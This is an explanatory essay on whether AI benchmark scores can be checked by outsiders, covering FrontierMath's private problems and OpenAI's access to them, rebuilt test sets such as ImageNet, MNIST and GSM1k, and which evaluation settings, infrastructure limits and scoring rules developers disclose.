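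Epoch AI has published 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems and keeps the rest private, but OpenAI also has private problems from the benchmark. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems that form the benchmark's core. Epoch may test any company's model on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. Epoch also planned a holdout of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the statements but not the solutions.

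Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes which private problems OpenAI had before the June 2026 revision. OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 private problems, with solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20 problems and their solutions.

OpenAI could therefore train on most of the test, which its competitors cannot do. Epoch checks for this by comparing a model's score on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its score on the held-out problems.

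| Model and tier | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, scores in the middle column would probably be higher. In Tier 4 they were lower, and after the GPT-5.2 Pro result Epoch AI reported no evidence of overfitting, meaning that the model did not seem tuned to the problems OpenAI could see. For GPT-5.4 Pro, Epoch found neither difference statistically significant.

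This is only mildly reassuring. The held-out part of Tiers 1–3 has 53 problems, which gives the ten-point difference a standard error of about 7.5 points, so only a gap of roughly 15 points would stand out from chance. In Tier 4, two models did far better on the held-out problems, which suggests that those 20 are easier. If so, they could hide an unfair advantage on the other 28. A better check would compare these gaps with the gap for a model from another company that has seen neither group. If Google's model also did 30 points better on the held-out problems, the difference would come from the problems and not from OpenAI's access.

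Held-out problems also become less secret each time the custodian tests a model that it can reach only through the developer, because the developer receives the questions. Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after its usual connection kept timing out, so the text of the problems went to OpenAI's servers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests (unrelated to the ARC science questions), calls one of its hidden sets "semi-private" because testing exposes the items to developers in this way. The custodian keeps the reference answers, and a developer can promise not to store the questions, but outsiders can't check that it keeps the promise.

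| Arrangement | What an outsider can check | What an outsider can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Public items and answers | The score, with a rerun, and the quality of every item | Whether the model saw the answers in training |
| Public unsolved problems | Every published proof, without using the model | The model's failures, without paying for a rerun |
| Held-out set | The custodian's code and any sample items | The score, the secret items and whether anyone leaked them |

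For FrontierMath, the bottom row means that an outsider can read Epoch's prompt and code and study the records of its runs on the 12 public problems. This helps the outsider understand the protocol, but it is nearly worthless as a check on a score, because a score of 50% on 12 problems has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

### Does a custodian's rerun count?

A benchmark's custodian can certainly repeat an evaluation, but external reproducibility also requires independence from the developer and an explanation for any difference in results. How independent a custodian is depends on whose model it tests. Epoch AI, the custodian of FrontierMath, has a tie to OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark and owns most of its problems, but has no such tie to Google. Under their agreement, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who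 wrote problems didn't know OpenAI was involved. Epoch has since published the terms and acknowledged that it should have been clearer.

Explaining why two scores differ is harder. When a custodian and a developer get different scores, as Epoch and OpenAI did for o3, they may not have used the same problems. OpenAI could score its models on only 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, because it lacked solutions to the rest. GPT-5.4 Pro got 52% on those 237 and 50% on all 290, so the choice of problems alone accounts for two points. The custodian can calculate this from its results on each problem, but the public can't unless the custodian publishes those results.

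A custodian's rerun should count as an external reproduction if the custodian is independent of the developer, uses the same version and items, does its own scoring and publishes its protocol. It shows that one outsider has reproduced the score, but not that outsiders in general can, because nobody can check the custodian. An index that gives the same point to a custodian's rerun and to an evaluation any outsider can reproduce hides a large difference.

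Often the developer has no score of its own for the custodian to reproduce. These cases fit better under indicator 46 of the 2023 index, on third-party evaluation of capabilities. Bommasani and colleagues award the point if a third party has tested the model and published the results, and the developer's own materials mention them, even if the test items and answers stay secret.

A custodian could make its scores easier to check without publishing the test by giving a copy to a second independent organisation, which would run the same models on it. Epoch would need OpenAI's written permission to do this with the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI commissioned.

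## When is a described facsimile good enough?

Researchers have rebuilt several well-known benchmarks, and their results are the best evidence of how much a description must include for an outsider to build the "reasonable facsimile" that the 2023 index accepts. Their task was easier than reproducing a private test, because they could compare their copies with the originals.

### What the description has to contain

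An outsider who wants to copy the private test of 300 chemistry questions from the earlier example first needs to know where the developer got its questions, since exam papers, textbooks and newly commissioned questions would make quite different tests. The outsider also needs to know what period the questions come from. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, using only pictures uploaded at around the same time as the originals, because cars and mobile phones had changed a lot since then.

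The outsider also needs the rules for choosing among candidate questions. A developer may have thrown out ambiguous questions, or questions that an earlier model could already answer. Filtering with a model can make a test much harder, and outsiders may be unable to repeat the filtering. The developers of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, wrote many questions and discarded those that a version of GPT-3 got right. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, knew the exact rule but could not rebuild the filtered part of the benchmark, because that version of GPT-3 is no longer available.

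If people wrote or labelled the items, the description should include their instructions and say who they were and what the developer paid them. "Graduate level" is too vague as a difficulty target, so the description should give one that someone else can apply, such as the number of steps in a solution or the share of chemistry students who get a question right. It should also specify the answer format, and Haimes and colleagues particularly recommend matching the number of answer options.

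Finally, the outsider needs some real items, because they show patterns that a developer may not think to describe. In TruthfulQA, many questions begin with "What happens if", and the United States appears far more often than any other country. "I have no comment" is almost always the correct answer when it is among the options. A model could gain points by learning to choose it, so a copy without this pattern might be harder. Haimes and colleagues even recommend that the copy include mistakes like those in the original.

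MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 1994, shows how much a description can leave out. Its developers made it from a larger American collection and explained how in two paragraphs. Yadav and Bottou tried to repeat the process in *Cold Case* (2019). Bottou had co-written one of the papers containing the description. The instructions for choosing the 60,000 training digits were nearly sufficient, but following them produced one zero too many and one eight too few. The extra zero was a duplicate that the developers had removed without saying so.

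The two paragraphs were much less useful for processing the images, because they didn't explain how to crop a digit, which specks to ignore or how to round its position. Yadav and Bottou worked out these details over several versions by comparing their images with the originals and drawing on old software they knew. They also discovered a rounding error that leaves the average MNIST digit half a pixel off centre. Models trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the standard test. The developers presumably didn't know about the error, so they couldn't have described it, and an outsider without the original images could hardly have found it.

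*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in several languages, is closer to a developer's private test. Its developers publish their methods, results and some example items, but withhold the live test sentences, their intended meanings and the scoring anchors. They argue that, because the procedures are fully specified, an independent team could build a comparable set. This is plausible, but the team would have to write its own scoring anchors, so its graders could be stricter or more lenient than the original graders even if the sentences were equally hard.

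### Rebuilt image tests

Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, to find out whether a decade of competition on the same test images had inflated scores. For CIFAR-10, they chose 2,000 new images from the same source as the originals. Two of the researchers, both graduate students, did the labelling that paid students had done for the first set.

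For ImageNet, the researchers collected candidate photographs from Flickr and showed each one to at least ten crowd workers, who picked the images that contained a given object. The share of workers who pick an image is its selection frequency. A clear photograph of a throne might have a selection frequency of 100%, and a confusing one 60%. The researchers also had workers rate a sample of the original images, then chose 10,000 new ones with a similar spread of selection frequencies.

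Every model did worse on the new images.

| Model | Original test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best CIFAR-10 model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| An early CIFAR-10 network (cudaconvnet) | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 points |
| Best ImageNet model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
| An early ImageNet network (AlexNet) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |

All the models scored lower, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but their ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues suspected that the new images were slightly harder. They doubted that overfitting to the old images was the main cause, because newer models lost fewer points even though researchers had had more time to tune them to those images.

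To test this, the researchers made two more ImageNet sets from the same pool of photographs. Their first set, with matched selection frequencies, had produced an average score 11.8 points below the original. The average was only 3.2 points below the original on a set of images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2.1 points above it on a set of the images with the highest selection frequencies. The researchers had reviewed all three sets and removed wrong labels. An outsider who had only the description "correctly labelled Flickr photographs that most workers approved" could therefore have got an average score anywhere in a 14-point range, about the difference between the best ImageNet model and one from several years earlier.

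The first set was harder than the original, even though their selection frequencies were matched. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) gives one reason. Only about ten workers judged each image, so the selection frequencies were rough estimates, and some images got high ones by luck. The original developers had already filtered out most unclear images, but the new pool still contained many. Among images that eight out of ten workers picked, the new ones were therefore more likely than the originals to be unclear images with a high frequency due to luck.

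They compare this to flipping coins. Suppose one pile contains only two-headed coins and another only fair ones. Someone flips every coin ten times and, from the fair pile, keeps only the coins that land heads every time, roughly one in a thousand. The two groups now have identical records, but their results will differ over the next ten flips.

In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues work out how much of the bias remains when *n* workers rate each image. The new set then behaves like a mixture, and the share of it that has the intended spread of selection frequencies is

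$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta},$$

where α and β are two numbers that describe the spread in the unfiltered pool. The rest of the mixture looks like the pool. If α and β are both 2, ten workers per image give a share of 71% and forty give 91%. More ratings shrink the error but never quite remove it.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers rate each image again. The original images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, although the new ones had come out slightly ahead in the first experiment. Correcting for this explained all but 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop. The correction also weakens the argument against overfitting, because newer ImageNet models no longer clearly lost less than older ones. But if heavy tuning had inflated the newer models' scores, one would expect them to have lost more than the older ones, and they didn't.

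The same thing could easily happen with the chemistry test. If an outsider's writers produce mostly hard questions, and the outsider keeps those that seven out of ten students solve, some questions will have been kept by luck, and a second group of students would do worse on them. The developer's description should therefore say how many people tried each question, and the outsider should measure the difficulty of the finished test with new people.

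Yadav and Bottou had much better material because they could work from the original source of MNIST's digits. MNIST's developers had prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. Yadav and Bottou recovered the procedure and used it to recreate the lost digits. One standard network misclassified 0.82% of the released digits and 1.08% of the recreated ones. The other models also tended to do slightly worse on the recreated digits, but their ranking was almost the same on both sets. The match isn't perfect, since nearly half of the released digits came from 48 writers with neat handwriting.

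### Rebuilt language tests

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, rebuilt GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, because they suspected that some language models had seen its questions in training. Human writers produced the new set, GSM1k, without using language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems of a certain difficulty and wrote new ones with the same number of solution steps. The researchers estimated the number of steps in each original problem by counting the calculations in its published solution, which they admit is a rough measure.

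The researchers started with 2,108 problems. A second group of people solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers dropped any problem where the two answers differed, leaving 1,419. A quality audit reduced this to 1,375. Because large numbers are harder for models, the researchers then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's, which left 1,205.

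Zhang and colleagues checked how closely GSM1k matches GSM8K in three ways. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts. Guessing would give 20%, and luck could easily account for the difference. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two language models trained on data from before GSM8K's release, scored about the same on both sets.

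The worst of the other models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K (an earlier version of the paper gave 13). Most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did about equally well on both. Since people found the new problems no harder, difficulty probably doesn't explain the larger drops.

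The check with old models is weaker than it looks, as Haimes and colleagues point out about their own work. If two tests differ only in their hardest questions, a weak model will get similar scores on both because it can't answer those questions on either. Its scores therefore can't show that the tests are equally hard for a strong model. Haimes and colleagues tried to improve their old models' performance by giving them solved examples and letting them choose several answers.

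Their new test covers questions about misconceptions from the part of TruthfulQA that GPT-3 had not filtered. They wrote it by hand, using a randomly chosen original as the pattern for each new question. Before using it, they required it to pass four tests of being "sufficiently indistinguishable" from the original:

- Models older than TruthfulQA score about the same on both sets.
- A language model trained to sort the questions into old and new does no better than guessing.
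- A numerical measure of how similar the questions are to one another in meaning gives comparable results for both sets.
- People cannot pick out the new questions.

The new set passed all four tests. The three old models' scores differed by 1.3, 1.2 and 3.3 points between the two sets. People shown two public questions and one new one picked out the new one 31.3% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. Haimes and colleagues then ran 20 models, and some scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. GPT-4 scored 11.1 points higher.

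The 16-point gap is hard to explain by a difference in difficulty. However, the differences for two of the old models had margins of 7 and 8 points, so the new questions could have been several points harder and still passed the test. Haimes and colleagues conclude that any statistically significant gap must come from the benchmark being public, which seems too confident for the smaller gaps.

They also applied their tests to the 50 GSM1k problems that were public at the time. Software could distinguish these slightly from GSM8K problems, whereas Zhang and colleagues' human judges had barely beaten chance. GSM1k may still be a good copy, since a difference in wording that software can detect may not affect how hard the problems are.

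### Difficulty, overfitting and luck

A score on a facsimile is useful only if the outsider can tell why it differs from the developer's. Recht and colleagues split the difference into three parts. Let *A* be the score on an actual test and *P* the score the model would get on an endless supply of fresh items of the same kind. Then

$$A_{old} - A_{new} = (A_{old} - P_{old}) + (P_{old} - P_{new}) + (P_{new} - A_{new}).$$

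The first bracket is how much the original items raise the model's score through contamination, overfitting or a lucky selection of items. The second is the difference in difficulty between the original and new items. The third is luck in the selection of the new items, and an outsider knows only the total of all three, on the left.

Suppose a developer reports a score of 84% on 1,000 private items, and the model gets 79% on an outsider's 500 new ones. The gap is 5 points, and its standard error is

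$$\sqrt{\frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{1000} + \frac{0.79 \times 0.21}{500}} = 0.0216,$$

or about 2.2 points. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.8 to 9.2 points, so luck alone probably doesn't explain it.

To estimate the difference in difficulty, the outsider needs a reference model, which is a model with a known score on the original items and no reason to have an advantage on them. Suppose this model scores 70% on the original and 66% on the copy. If the new items' difficulty lowers both models' scores by 4 points, only 1 point of the gap is left for contamination or overfitting. The reference model's drop is also uncertain, and treating the two drops as independent gives the remaining point a standard error of about 3.4 points. The true figure is probably smaller because both models answered the same items. Most of the gap may well be due to difficulty, but the outsider can neither accuse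 the developer of inflating its score nor rule that out.

Simple subtraction also assumes that harder items cost every model the same number of points. The CIFAR-10 results show that this can be badly wrong, since the best model lost 2.9 points and an early one lost 11. Recht and colleagues found that a different scale fits their ImageNet results better:

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{new}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{old}) + v.$$

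Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a position on a bell curve into a percentage, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. The numbers *u* and *v* are the same for all models. If the items in both sets vary equally in difficulty, *u* is 1, and a single reference model is enough to find *v*. In the example, 70% and 66% correspond to 0.524 and 0.412, so *v* is −0.112. The developer's 84% corresponds to 0.994, and subtracting 0.112 gives 0.882, or 81.1%. On this scale, difficulty explains about 2.9 of the 5 points and leaves 2.1 unexplained instead of 1.

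Nobody can tell from one reference model which calculation is right. With several reference models, the outsider could fit the line and see whether the developer's model falls below it. Those that score close to 84% would be the most useful, because the outsider would hardly have to extrapolate.

If the developer's model falls clearly below the line, contamination is only one possible reason. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test questions, as a sign of whether it had been trained on them. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to lose more points on GSM1k. But Math-Shepherd, which had one of the largest drops, assigned it a relatively low probability, and the Llemma models showed hardly any drop even though their training data included a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected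 training data similar to the benchmark, or chose the final version of a model by its benchmark score. Neither requires training on the test questions, and both could happen with a private test that the developer uses repeatedly.

Contamination from the original test may also raise a model's score on a facsimile. In *CleanScore* (2026), researchers leaked the original wording of test items to a model and measured how much of the effect carried over to paraphrases it had never seen. If much of it does, a facsimile that follows the original items closely will have an inflated score too, and the gap between the two scores will understate the effect of contamination. Outsiders therefore face a trade-off, because a close copy is more likely to match the original in difficulty, but a looser one is better at exposing memorised answers.

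### Tests of a reasonable facsimile

These experiments suggest some ways to define "reasonable". The table shows which tests researchers have stated and which are only proposals.

| Test | Requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Models older than the original show no significant difference in score | Stated by Haimes and colleagues |
| Difficulty within a margin | The 95% interval for each reference model's difference lies inside a margin chosen beforehand | Proposal |
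| Ranking | Reference models finish in the same order, apart from near-ties | Proposal, based on results from Recht and colleagues and from Yadav and Bottou |
| Blind judges | People cannot pick out the new items | Stated by Haimes and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check |
| Software | A trained classifier and a measure of similarity in meaning find no significant difference | Stated by Haimes and colleagues |

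Small test sets can easily meet a requirement of "no significant difference". If a reference model scores around 70% and each set has 50 items, a difference of less than about 18 points won't be significant. Requiring the difference to fall within a set margin avoids this, because the builder has to show that the sets are close, not just fail to find a difference.

A narrow margin requires many items. Suppose the original has 1,000 items and a reference model scores exactly 70% on both sets. The outsider would need about 480 new items to show that the difference is within 5 points, and about 8,600 to show that it is within 3. For most private tests, 5 points is probably the narrowest margin anyone can achieve.

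Keeping the models in the same order is a much easier requirement. The rebuilt ImageNet test would meet it, despite the drop of nearly 12 points. A matching order is enough to check a developer's claim that its model beats another one, but not a claim that the model scores 84%.

Blind judges can catch obvious differences in style or subject, but they aren't good at judging how hard a test is for a model. According to Recht and colleagues, people did about as well on the new CIFAR-10 images as on the old ones, while every model did worse. A facsimile should therefore have to pass a test with reference models, even if the judges approve it.

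All of these tests require the original items. Only the developer can run reference models on a private test, so outsiders depend on it to publish the results. It could run five or six openly downloadable models on the test and publish their scores beside its own, and an outsider could then run the same models on the facsimile. This would take the developer little effort and reveal none of its questions, but the 2023 notes contain no such request. The developer could also test its description by hiring writers who have seen nothing else to produce a second set of items, then comparing the reference models' scores on the two sets. Both ideas are proposals, but without something like them a scorer has to guess whether the description is good enough.

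### The developer's exact number

Even an excellent facsimile can't confirm that the developer's model scored 84%, because that figure depends partly on which 1,000 items the developer happened to use. An outsider with an unlimited supply of equally difficult questions could still get a result that differs from 84% by about 2.3 points in either direction through chance alone. With 500 new questions, the difference could be about 4 points either way.

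Within that range, the outsider can't detect an arithmetic mistake, a faulty answer key, a decision to leave out 20 awkward items or a score of 82% reported as 84%. When the gap is larger, the developer can reply that the new questions are harder, and the outsider can't convincingly rebut this without reference scores. A facsimile is better suited to catching large exaggerations, such as the 16 points that Haimes and colleagues found.

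A developer can avoid much of this by setting some items aside at the start. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, recommends that benchmark developers reserve a random fraction of their items and release it separately, or share it on request with people who agree not to pass it on. Because the split is random, neither part is systematically harder. A developer with 1,000 private items could release 200 of them with its score on those 200. Outsiders could rerun that part exactly and model new questions on it, while the other 800 items stayed secret.

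## How much of the protocol must be disclosed?

An outsider who has the developer's test items still needs the protocol to rerun the test. Bommasani and colleagues asked in 2023 for enough detail to explain a discrepancy, and Wan and colleagues asked in 2025 for code and prompts, but neither request lists the details that determine a score. Whether a missing detail matters depends on how much it can change the score and whether an outsider could find it by trial and error.

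The list of details that evaluators need to disclose has grown since 2024, when Biderman and colleagues advised them to share their exact prompts, code and model outputs. That advice was mostly about tests in which a model answers questions. Many newer tests are agentic, meaning that the model works through a long task using tools on a computer. In these tests, even the computer's memory can affect the score.

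### The model and its settings

A model's name often doesn't identify exactly which model was tested. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results in *Evaluation Cards*. In one of their examples, Hugging Face reports a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, while another evaluator, Arcadia Impact, reports 61.8%. The example gives no model size, and Llama 3.2 is a family of models that range from 1 billion to 90 billion weights. If the two organisations tested different sizes, their scores don't conflict.

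A model's score can also depend on which company runs it. A reseller may store the model's weights at lower precision to save memory, use different default settings or handle instructions differently from the developer. In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) scored 18 models on how repetitive and formulaic their writing is. They reached six of the models through resellers, including those with the best and worst overall scores, and a seventh through a custom connection. They did not check whether using resellers affected the scores, so someone who gets a different score from the developer's own service couldn't tell whether the reseller caused the difference.

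Some vendors also offer routers, which choose a model for each request and can change their choice without notice. *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer systems, excludes routers so that every result comes from a named model version.

Many models also have a setting for how much reasoning they do before answering. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs run faster, used the "max" setting for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 and "high" for the other models. According to its documentation, these labels don't equalise the amount of computation across developers. An outsider who knows that a model ran on "high" can therefore rerun its test on the same setting, but can't assume that comparing it with another company's model on "high" is fair.

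### Prompts, sampling and length limits

Changing only the format of the prompt can change a score substantially. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% with one format and 26.5% with another on the same science questions. The developer should therefore publish everything the model receives, in order, including the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the question) and any solved examples. The common description "five-shot" gives the number of solved examples but doesn't identify them.

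An agent's system prompt may come partly from the tool that runs the model, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. *InfraBench* leaves the tool's built-in instructions and other defaults unchanged, and records the versions of both the tool and the model. An outsider can then install the same version of the tool, if the vendor still offers it, without needing a list of its defaults.

Temperature, the most familiar sampling setting, controls how likely a model is to choose less probable tokens. At a temperature of 0, it always chooses the most probable one. *SkillsBench* (2026), a test of whether packaged instructions help agents, uses 0 to reduce randomness. Hosted models' outputs can still vary at that setting, because tiny rounding differences on the server can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. If a developer reports only "default settings", the outsider also has to assume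 that the provider hasn't changed them.

A model that reaches its output limit before giving an answer usually gets no credit, even if it was close to solving the problem. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that a model performs by typing commands, reports that the errors remaining in its version 4.0 are mostly refusals or cases where the model reached its output limit before finishing.

A separate limit sets how much of the earlier conversation the model can still see. *SkillsBench* keeps 8,000 tokens and drops the oldest turns. *RSIBench-Infra* (2026), in which agents try to speed up the training and running of AI models, allows 1 million. A long task would be much harder with the 8,000-token limit, because the model could no longer see its own earlier work.

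### Tools, time and computing power

Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for combinations of a model and an agent tool, because the choice of tool can change performance. The machine on which the agent works is easier to overlook, and the best measurement of its effect comes from a developer. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six limits on memory and processing power, keeping the Claude model, harness and tasks the same.

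| Resource limit | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (the recommended amount) | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No difference beyond chance |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

The extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mostly stopped tasks from crashing. This hardly changed the score, because the agent would have failed most of the crashed tasks anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6, so the agent was solving problems it couldn't solve before.

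In one task, the agent has to fit a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large set of Python packages, which works on a machine with plenty of memory but exhausts the memory of a small one before the agent has written any code. Others code the calculations themselves and don't need the packages. The memory limit therefore determines which approach succeeds.

Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction in its other models, though the size varied, and it did not rigorously test models from other companies. On 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. The 6-point effect is the difference between the two extremes, and across more moderate limits the spread was just under 2 points. An outsider who guesses the limits sensibly may therefore get a score close to the developer's, but even 2 points can be more than the gap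 between two leading models.

Anthropic ran the experiment because its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Terminal-Bench had published recommended memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system stopped any task that exceeded these amounts, even briefly, while the leaderboard's provider allowed tasks to exceed them temporarily. Both could truthfully have reported using the recommended resources. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to state two numbers for each task, the amount the system guarantees and the amount at which it stops the task. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to recalibrate the resources for version 4.0.

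When a task has a time limit, the speed of the model's replies can also affect its score. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a study of scaffolds, reports that its Terminal-Bench runs used a "fast" service tier and at most four agents per server, though the researchers did not measure how the tier affected scores. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, but has not measured this formally. A developer can reserve hardware for its own tests, but an outsider usually can't. Disclosing the service tier and run dates would help explain a discrepancy but wouldn't let an outsider recreate the conditions.

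### Attempts, failed runs and exclusions

The number of attempts can matter more than any of these settings. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each item on any one attempt, and the developer lets it try five times. The average over all attempts will be about 30%. If a single success is enough, the expected score is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^5 = 0.83,$$

or 83%. If the model has to succeed at least three times out of five, the expected score is only 16%. All three figures could come from the same set of answers, so the developer has to state how it combined them as well as how many it collected.

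Runs also fail for reasons unrelated to the task. In *RSIBench-Infra*, Claude Opus 5.5 has scores on only 10 of the 20 tasks, because Anthropic's API stopped the others as possible violations of its safety policy. All of Claude's averages are based on those ten. If a model averaged 60 points on ten tasks, counting another ten that were stopped as zeros would lower its average to 30. The 60 is a better guide to the model's ability on tasks that are allowed to run, while the 30 is a better guide to what a customer would get. *RSIBench-Infra* names the missing tasks, so readers who have the scores for each task can compare all the models on the same ten.

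*Accelerate Bench* sensibly excludes runs interrupted by an outside API failure or a cancelled server, but keeps those in which the agent itself used too much memory. This rule still leaves some room for judgement, since Anthropic's experiment shows that a brief spike in memory may stop a task under one system but not under another.

The rule in *SkillsBench* is more worrying. It selects three results per task, preferring complete runs that ended in a normal pass or fail, and uses a run that timed out only when no such run is available. If a model solves 60% of the runs it finishes but times out on a fifth of all its runs, it succeeds on 48% of all its runs. Replacing every timeout with a finished run would raise the reported rate to 60%. The effect on the published scores depends on how often this happened and whether the agents or the servers caused the delays. But the rule is public, so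 an outsider can at least look for the problem.

### Scoring the answers

The developer also has to publish its rule for extracting answers and, if another model grades them, that model's version, prompt and settings. A lenient grader can raise a score by several points. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and two graders accept all of those answers. If the first also accepts 2% of the wrong answers, the model scores 60.8%. If the second accepts 15% of them, the model scores 66%. An outsider who knows only that "an AI model graded the answers" can't tell whether a difference like this comes from the grader or from a fault in the developer's result.

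### How much evaluators disclose now

Reuel and colleagues checked published results against a short list, which they call a minimal reproducibility record. For an ordinary test, the list has two fields, the temperature and the maximum number of output tokens. For an agentic test, it also includes the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. They count a result as incomplete if any required field is missing.

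Across all the benchmarks, 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked some protocol details. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. On MMLU-Pro, 4,975 of 5,079 results were incomplete in this way. None of the agentic results included the plan or the limits.

MMLU-Pro's own documentation fills 26 of the 28 fields in the broader reporting scheme that Reuel and colleagues use, but 98% of the results reported on the benchmark lack basic settings. This is strong evidence against the 2023 index's presumption that a score on a standard benchmark is reproducible enough.

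Undisclosed settings can make it hard for readers to tell why evaluators report different scores for the same model. Three organisations published GPT-5 scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Reuel and colleagues think differences in setup are the likely reason, but they don't identify which setting, if any, produced the gap. Of the 213 GPT-5 results they collected, 202 were reported without a temperature or a token limit.

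Developers disclosed even less than outsiders in the 180 cases where both had reported a score for the same model and benchmark. The developers' results had none of the basic fields filled in, compared with an average of 16.6% for the outsiders' results. This may be partly due to how the data was collected. Reuel and colleagues took the results from Every Eval Ever, a community repository that relies on software converters, copied leaderboards and contributions from users, so a setting that a developer printed only in a long PDF could easily have been missed. Some developers do publish the configurations behind their benchmark scores, as Meta did for its Llama 3.2 models.

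The record is also a crude measure of reproducibility. A result with both basic fields can still be impossible to rerun, because the record doesn't require the prompt. Reuel and colleagues also acknowledge that it leaves out random seeds and hardware. But a harness that only compares the probabilities of the answer options doesn't need a temperature or a token limit, and some hosted reasoning models don't let users set a temperature. The 4,975 incomplete results are evidence of poor reporting, but some of them may be reproducible, and some of the 104 complete ones may not be.

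The project's website has since published a lower figure, with 78% of results leaving at least one setup item undisclosed (EvalEval Coalition, *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*). The drop may not mean that evaluators have improved, because the collection has grown to 134,652 combinations and the website counts only the items that apply to each result, which may be a more lenient rule.

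### Code or a written description?

A written description is enough for a temperature or a time limit, but it can leave a procedure ambiguous. *SlopBench* penalises models for exceeding the requested length, on a scale that stops at 100. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 19.2, the worst of 18 models, because the program averages the excess lengths before applying the cap. If it capped each answer before averaging, the model would score 8.3. Most of the difference comes from three answers out of 1,120, which ran to more than 2,000 words when the prompt asked for 25 to 70. The description "We averaged the excess length and capped it at 100" could refer to either calculation.

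Roongta and colleagues give the exact formula, so a careful description can be enough. But they had to notice that the order mattered, whereas released code shows the order even if nobody noticed that it mattered.

*SlopBench* also shows that releasing code may not be enough to make an evaluation reproducible. Roongta and colleagues released their prompts, scoring program and all 19,928 model outputs, and anyone who runs the program on those outputs gets the published scores exactly. But nobody can regenerate the same outputs, because the release doesn't fix the software versions or include a complete record of the dates, sampling settings or random seeds.

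An outsider can reproduce an average score without getting identical outputs, since the rerun's score only has to match the original to within chance variation. If it doesn't, the provider may have changed its default temperature or updated the model since the original run, and without the missing records the outsider can't tell which. Roongta and colleagues plan to record the dates, provider settings and failed calls in future, along with hashes, short fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed.

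The stored outputs can also be used to check exclusions. *SlopBench* should have 20,160 outputs, but 232 are missing, and GPT-5.6 Luna has none for six of the 27 workplace-chat tasks. When Roongta and colleagues rescored the models on only the tasks that all 18 had completed, the top and bottom of the ranking stayed the same and seven models in the middle moved. Because the files are public, outsiders can repeat this check without paying for new outputs.

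Once a developer retires a hosted model, code that sends prompts to it stops working, and recomputing scores from stored outputs may be the only check left. With a downloadable model, people can avoid this by keeping a copy of the weights. For other models, the developer could announce a retirement date with each score, or keep old versions available to researchers. Reuel and colleagues have a field for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, but nobody had filled it in when they published, which is not surprising because the field is new and voluntary.

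An outsider may not have access to the model that the developer tested. A developer might evaluate an unreleased checkpoint (a version saved during training), then train the model further before release. Anyone who runs the published code on the released model would then be testing a different version. The developer should either repeat the evaluation on the released version or state that the score belongs to an earlier one.

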